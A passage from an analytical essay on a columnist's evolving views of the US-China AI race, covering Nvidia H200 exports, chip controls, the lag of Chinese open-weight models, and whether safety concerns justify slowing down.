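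Chinese companies still wanted the H200. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argued that the chip had arrived too late because Chinese products were already cornering the market. The price rise suggests that those products had not met demand, although a worldwide memory shortage may explain part of the increase.

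Even after Beijing refused the H200, Chinese companies could still use rented or smuggled Nvidia chips. The November 2026 rule makes renting harder, so refusing legal imports may hurt Beijing more from now on.

Thorbecke ended her column by saying it looked "more difficult than ever" for Nvidia to keep its foothold in China over the long run. The H200's reception supports her view, but Chinese companies were still placing large orders with Nvidia a year later. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules. At list prices, the orders were worth more than $35 billion.

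## What she thinks the AI race is about

What the US and China are competing for determines how much China's lack of Nvidia's best chips matters. In 2025 Thorbecke thought the winner might be the country whose AI the rest of the world used most. In December 2026 she took a different view, writing that winning had to mean building systems that stay under control.

### Her limited agreement with Jensen Huang

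Her July 2025 column, *Huang Is Right About the Real China AI Race*, starts from Huang's interview with CNN. Semafor's *Nvidia CEO downplays China risks ahead of Beijing trip* (2025) quotes his argument that China's military will not use American technology because "they simply can't rely on it". Thorbecke doubted this, but thought it mattered little whether he was right, since toughness on Chinese technology had become a rallying cry for both American parties.

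She took a different remark seriously. When CNN asked Huang whether it matters if companies adopt American or Chinese models, he replied, "In the end, I don't think it does." In the version that the Taipei Times reprinted, she inferred that he expects AI to become a commodity, with products so similar that buyers choose mainly on price. Cheap Chinese models would then appeal to customers everywhere. Victory might depend on "whose AI is most widely used by the rest of the world", and she thought this should be Silicon Valley's biggest worry.

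Huang had not gone that far. He also had little reason to worry about whose models people use, since Nvidia's chips can run either country's. Thorbecke did not dismiss the contest for computing power, and she called Nvidia its clearest near-term winner, but she doubted that the contest would decide who ultimately wins the AI race.

The commodity forecast had partly come true a year later. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work. By August 2026, however, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight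 model in September 2026 scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much.

Still, Anthropic's revenue shows that many customers were paying extra for a closed model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, says that businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models less than the leading closed ones.

### Why spreading AI needs different chips from leading in it

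In her September 2025 column on Chinese alternatives to Nvidia, which the Taipei Times reprinted, Thorbecke wrote that American companies had focused on beating the top benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most mental work. Those aims require the most advanced computing resources. Xi Jinping's AI+ initiative, by contrast, is meant to spread AI through Chinese society, and she thought it unclear how much the best technology mattered for that "if there are good enough tools to get the job done". The Council on Foreign Relations likewise notes that who is ahead may depend on how one defines the competition, and that the United States tends to define it as a race to AGI.

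The two aims use chips differently. A company training a leading model needs thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. If the chips are half as fast, it needs twice as many, with more links between them and more parts that can fail. It also has to run many experiments before the final training run, so slow chips delay the research too.

Finished models are easier to spread across weaker hardware. A hospital's record-keeping assistant and a factory's inspection system don't need to exchange results, so each can run on its own small group of older chips. Many such tasks also need only a small model.

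But even if China could do without Blackwell, it would still need many decent chips to spread AI through its economy. A shortage like the one that made Zhipu ration its coding service could also hold back AI+.

The contrast also fits Beijing's policy better than it fits Chinese AI companies. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several AI experts long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI was the goal to pursue. But Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cited Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along than many in the West realise in recursive self-improvement, one route to AGI in which AI systems improve their own abilities. Westerners miss this partly because Chinese researchers use different terms. Chinese companies working towards that goal want the best chips for the same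 reasons as their American rivals.

### Whether a lead in compute could be decisive

If AI soon advances far beyond human ability, "good enough" tools may not suffice. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that chip policy depends mainly on whether this will happen. It describes the case Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman made in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in all cognitive tasks, would be hard to imitate quickly. They think that if superintelligence is achievable, the US should tighten controls on the whole chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability", because delaying China by even a few years could give the US a permanent economic and military advantage.

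Such a lead might grow, according to Anthropic, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and find more ways to improve its training methods. It then uses its better models for part of the research on their successors, which speeds up the next round. A rival with fewer chips falls further behind each time, even if its researchers are just as good. Anthropic believes the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in the controls and stopped Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

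The company also expects governments to put new capabilities to military use within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policies it recommends. Yet it concedes a good deal to Thorbecke's view. It considers model intelligence more important than adoption at home or distribution abroad, partly because better models attract more users. But it accepts that China could make up for less intelligent models by putting them to use faster and selling cheap AI around the world.

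Brookings argued in February 2026 that looser export controls made sense because progress had levelled off and leading models had become hard to tell apart. The first premise has not held up well. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, calculates that the length of the tasks closed models can complete has been doubling every five and a half months. With Mythos Preview, it fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The second premise, which is close to Thorbecke's, can hold without a plateau, because models can stay similar while they all improve, provided the followers keep up.

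### How far behind the Chinese models are

Open-weight models have kept up fairly well with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights in November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, and Kimi K3 was 95.

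Mozilla puts the lag for open-weight models in general slightly longer, at about four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index and 4.4 months by the length of task a model can complete. All these measures leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which could make the true American lead longer. The comparison also excludes closed Chinese models, such as the more powerful version of Alibaba's latest model.

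A gap of three or four months between American and Chinese models is small when Huawei's expected output for 2026 is only about 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The American lead in chips has not produced a comparable lead in models. Anthropic attributes this to talented Chinese researchers, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. If the loopholes matter most, the gap should widen now that Washington has restricted renting Nvidia chips abroad.

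A lead of the same number of months would also matter more if progress sped up. When the length of task that models can handle doubles every five and a half months, a model three months ahead can handle tasks about one and a half times as long. If it doubled every month, that model could handle tasks eight times as long. So the small gap of 2026 does not refute Sullivan and Feldman, but their argument requires much faster progress and rivals who cannot speed up to match it.

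Recent progress depends less directly on compute than the argument for a decisive lead might suggest. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the US rule of January 2025. At full speed, ten thousand H200s, about as many as ByteDance had received by August 2026, could perform that many operations in around four months, although real training runs are much slower. A large Chinese company can therefore probably get enough chips to train one leading model.

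But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible if researchers need a lot of compute to discover better algorithms, as his company argued in May. (It also said that most gains had historically come from simply using more compute, which is harder to reconcile with his account of recent years.) If researchers do need that compute, the controls would hurt Chinese companies mainly by limiting how many ideas they can test. That is a handicap, but algorithms spread more easily than chips, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. This probably helps explain why the gap in models is so much smaller than the gap in hardware.

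So far the evidence fits Thorbecke's account better than the case for a decisive lead. That could change if AI begins to do most AI research, because the country with more compute could then do more of it.

### China as a reason not to slow down

In the autumn of 2026 Thorbecke turned to how the race affects safety. She opposes the argument, which Thompson sets out, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't because China won't.

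Thorbecke disputes the claim, often made by American companies, that China leaves them no choice. She wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that for them "the fiercest pressure comes from one another". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that some promoters of the race story seek government contracts or looser regulation, while others sincerely believe it.

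Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, had said that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they too could "feel the risks" that worried American companies. In her October column, Thorbecke responded that accelerating was wrong "on both sides of the Pacific". China already had nearly 1,000 large language models and was investing heavily in agents, systems that act with little supervision. If those systems were only months behind America's, she expected similar accidents there soon. She also pointed out that China regulates AI heavily, and concluded that the country was "no longer a convincing excuse for inaction from lawmakers in Washington".

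That conclusion holds better for some actions than for others. Making companies disclose the risks they find, which she has called for, would barely delay them, whatever China does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". But a three-month pause could use up a three-month lead if Chinese companies kept working. Chinese regulation is poor evidence that they would stop, and Thorbecke notes that the earlier rules emphasised political controls.

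Thorbecke has not clearly asked for a pause. In *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026), she dismissed the industry's slogan "pace the frontier" as "incredibly hollow", though she also wanted companies to put fewer resources into building a "machine God".

Anthropic believes a larger American lead would make caution easier, because companies and governments in a close race fear falling behind. Thorbecke would instead have the two countries talk, so that each learns enough about the other's fears and precautions that suspicion stops being "an excuse for reckless acceleration". She wants chips kept out of those talks. She objected to trading chip access for promises about safety, which she considers unrelated, as she had with tariffs in 2025.

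In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) added evidence that Chinese companies were taking safety more seriously. In one analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, developers had published a safety report with only 3.6%. Since then Tencent had released an 81-page report that included outside testing, and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that Raschka placed three months behind. She thought this weakened what she called America's favourite "but-China" argument, but doubted that the trend would be enough. The evidence shows that Chinese companies will take precautions, but not that they would slow down.

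She also wrote that she disliked calling every development in technology a race. If the two countries insisted on competing, she thought that being first to learn to control powerful AI would be a reasonable goal. Trump had said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and in her view success must then mean systems that are "inherently under control".

That view is about what governments should want, while her July 2025 column predicted what would happen in the market, and the two goals can conflict. Downloadable models have helped Chinese developers win users abroad. But a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, and Anthropic points out that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Thorbecke counts Alibaba's decision to keep its more powerful model closed as progress on safety. The decision also limits how widely people can use the model, and in 2025 she thought wide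 use might decide the contest.
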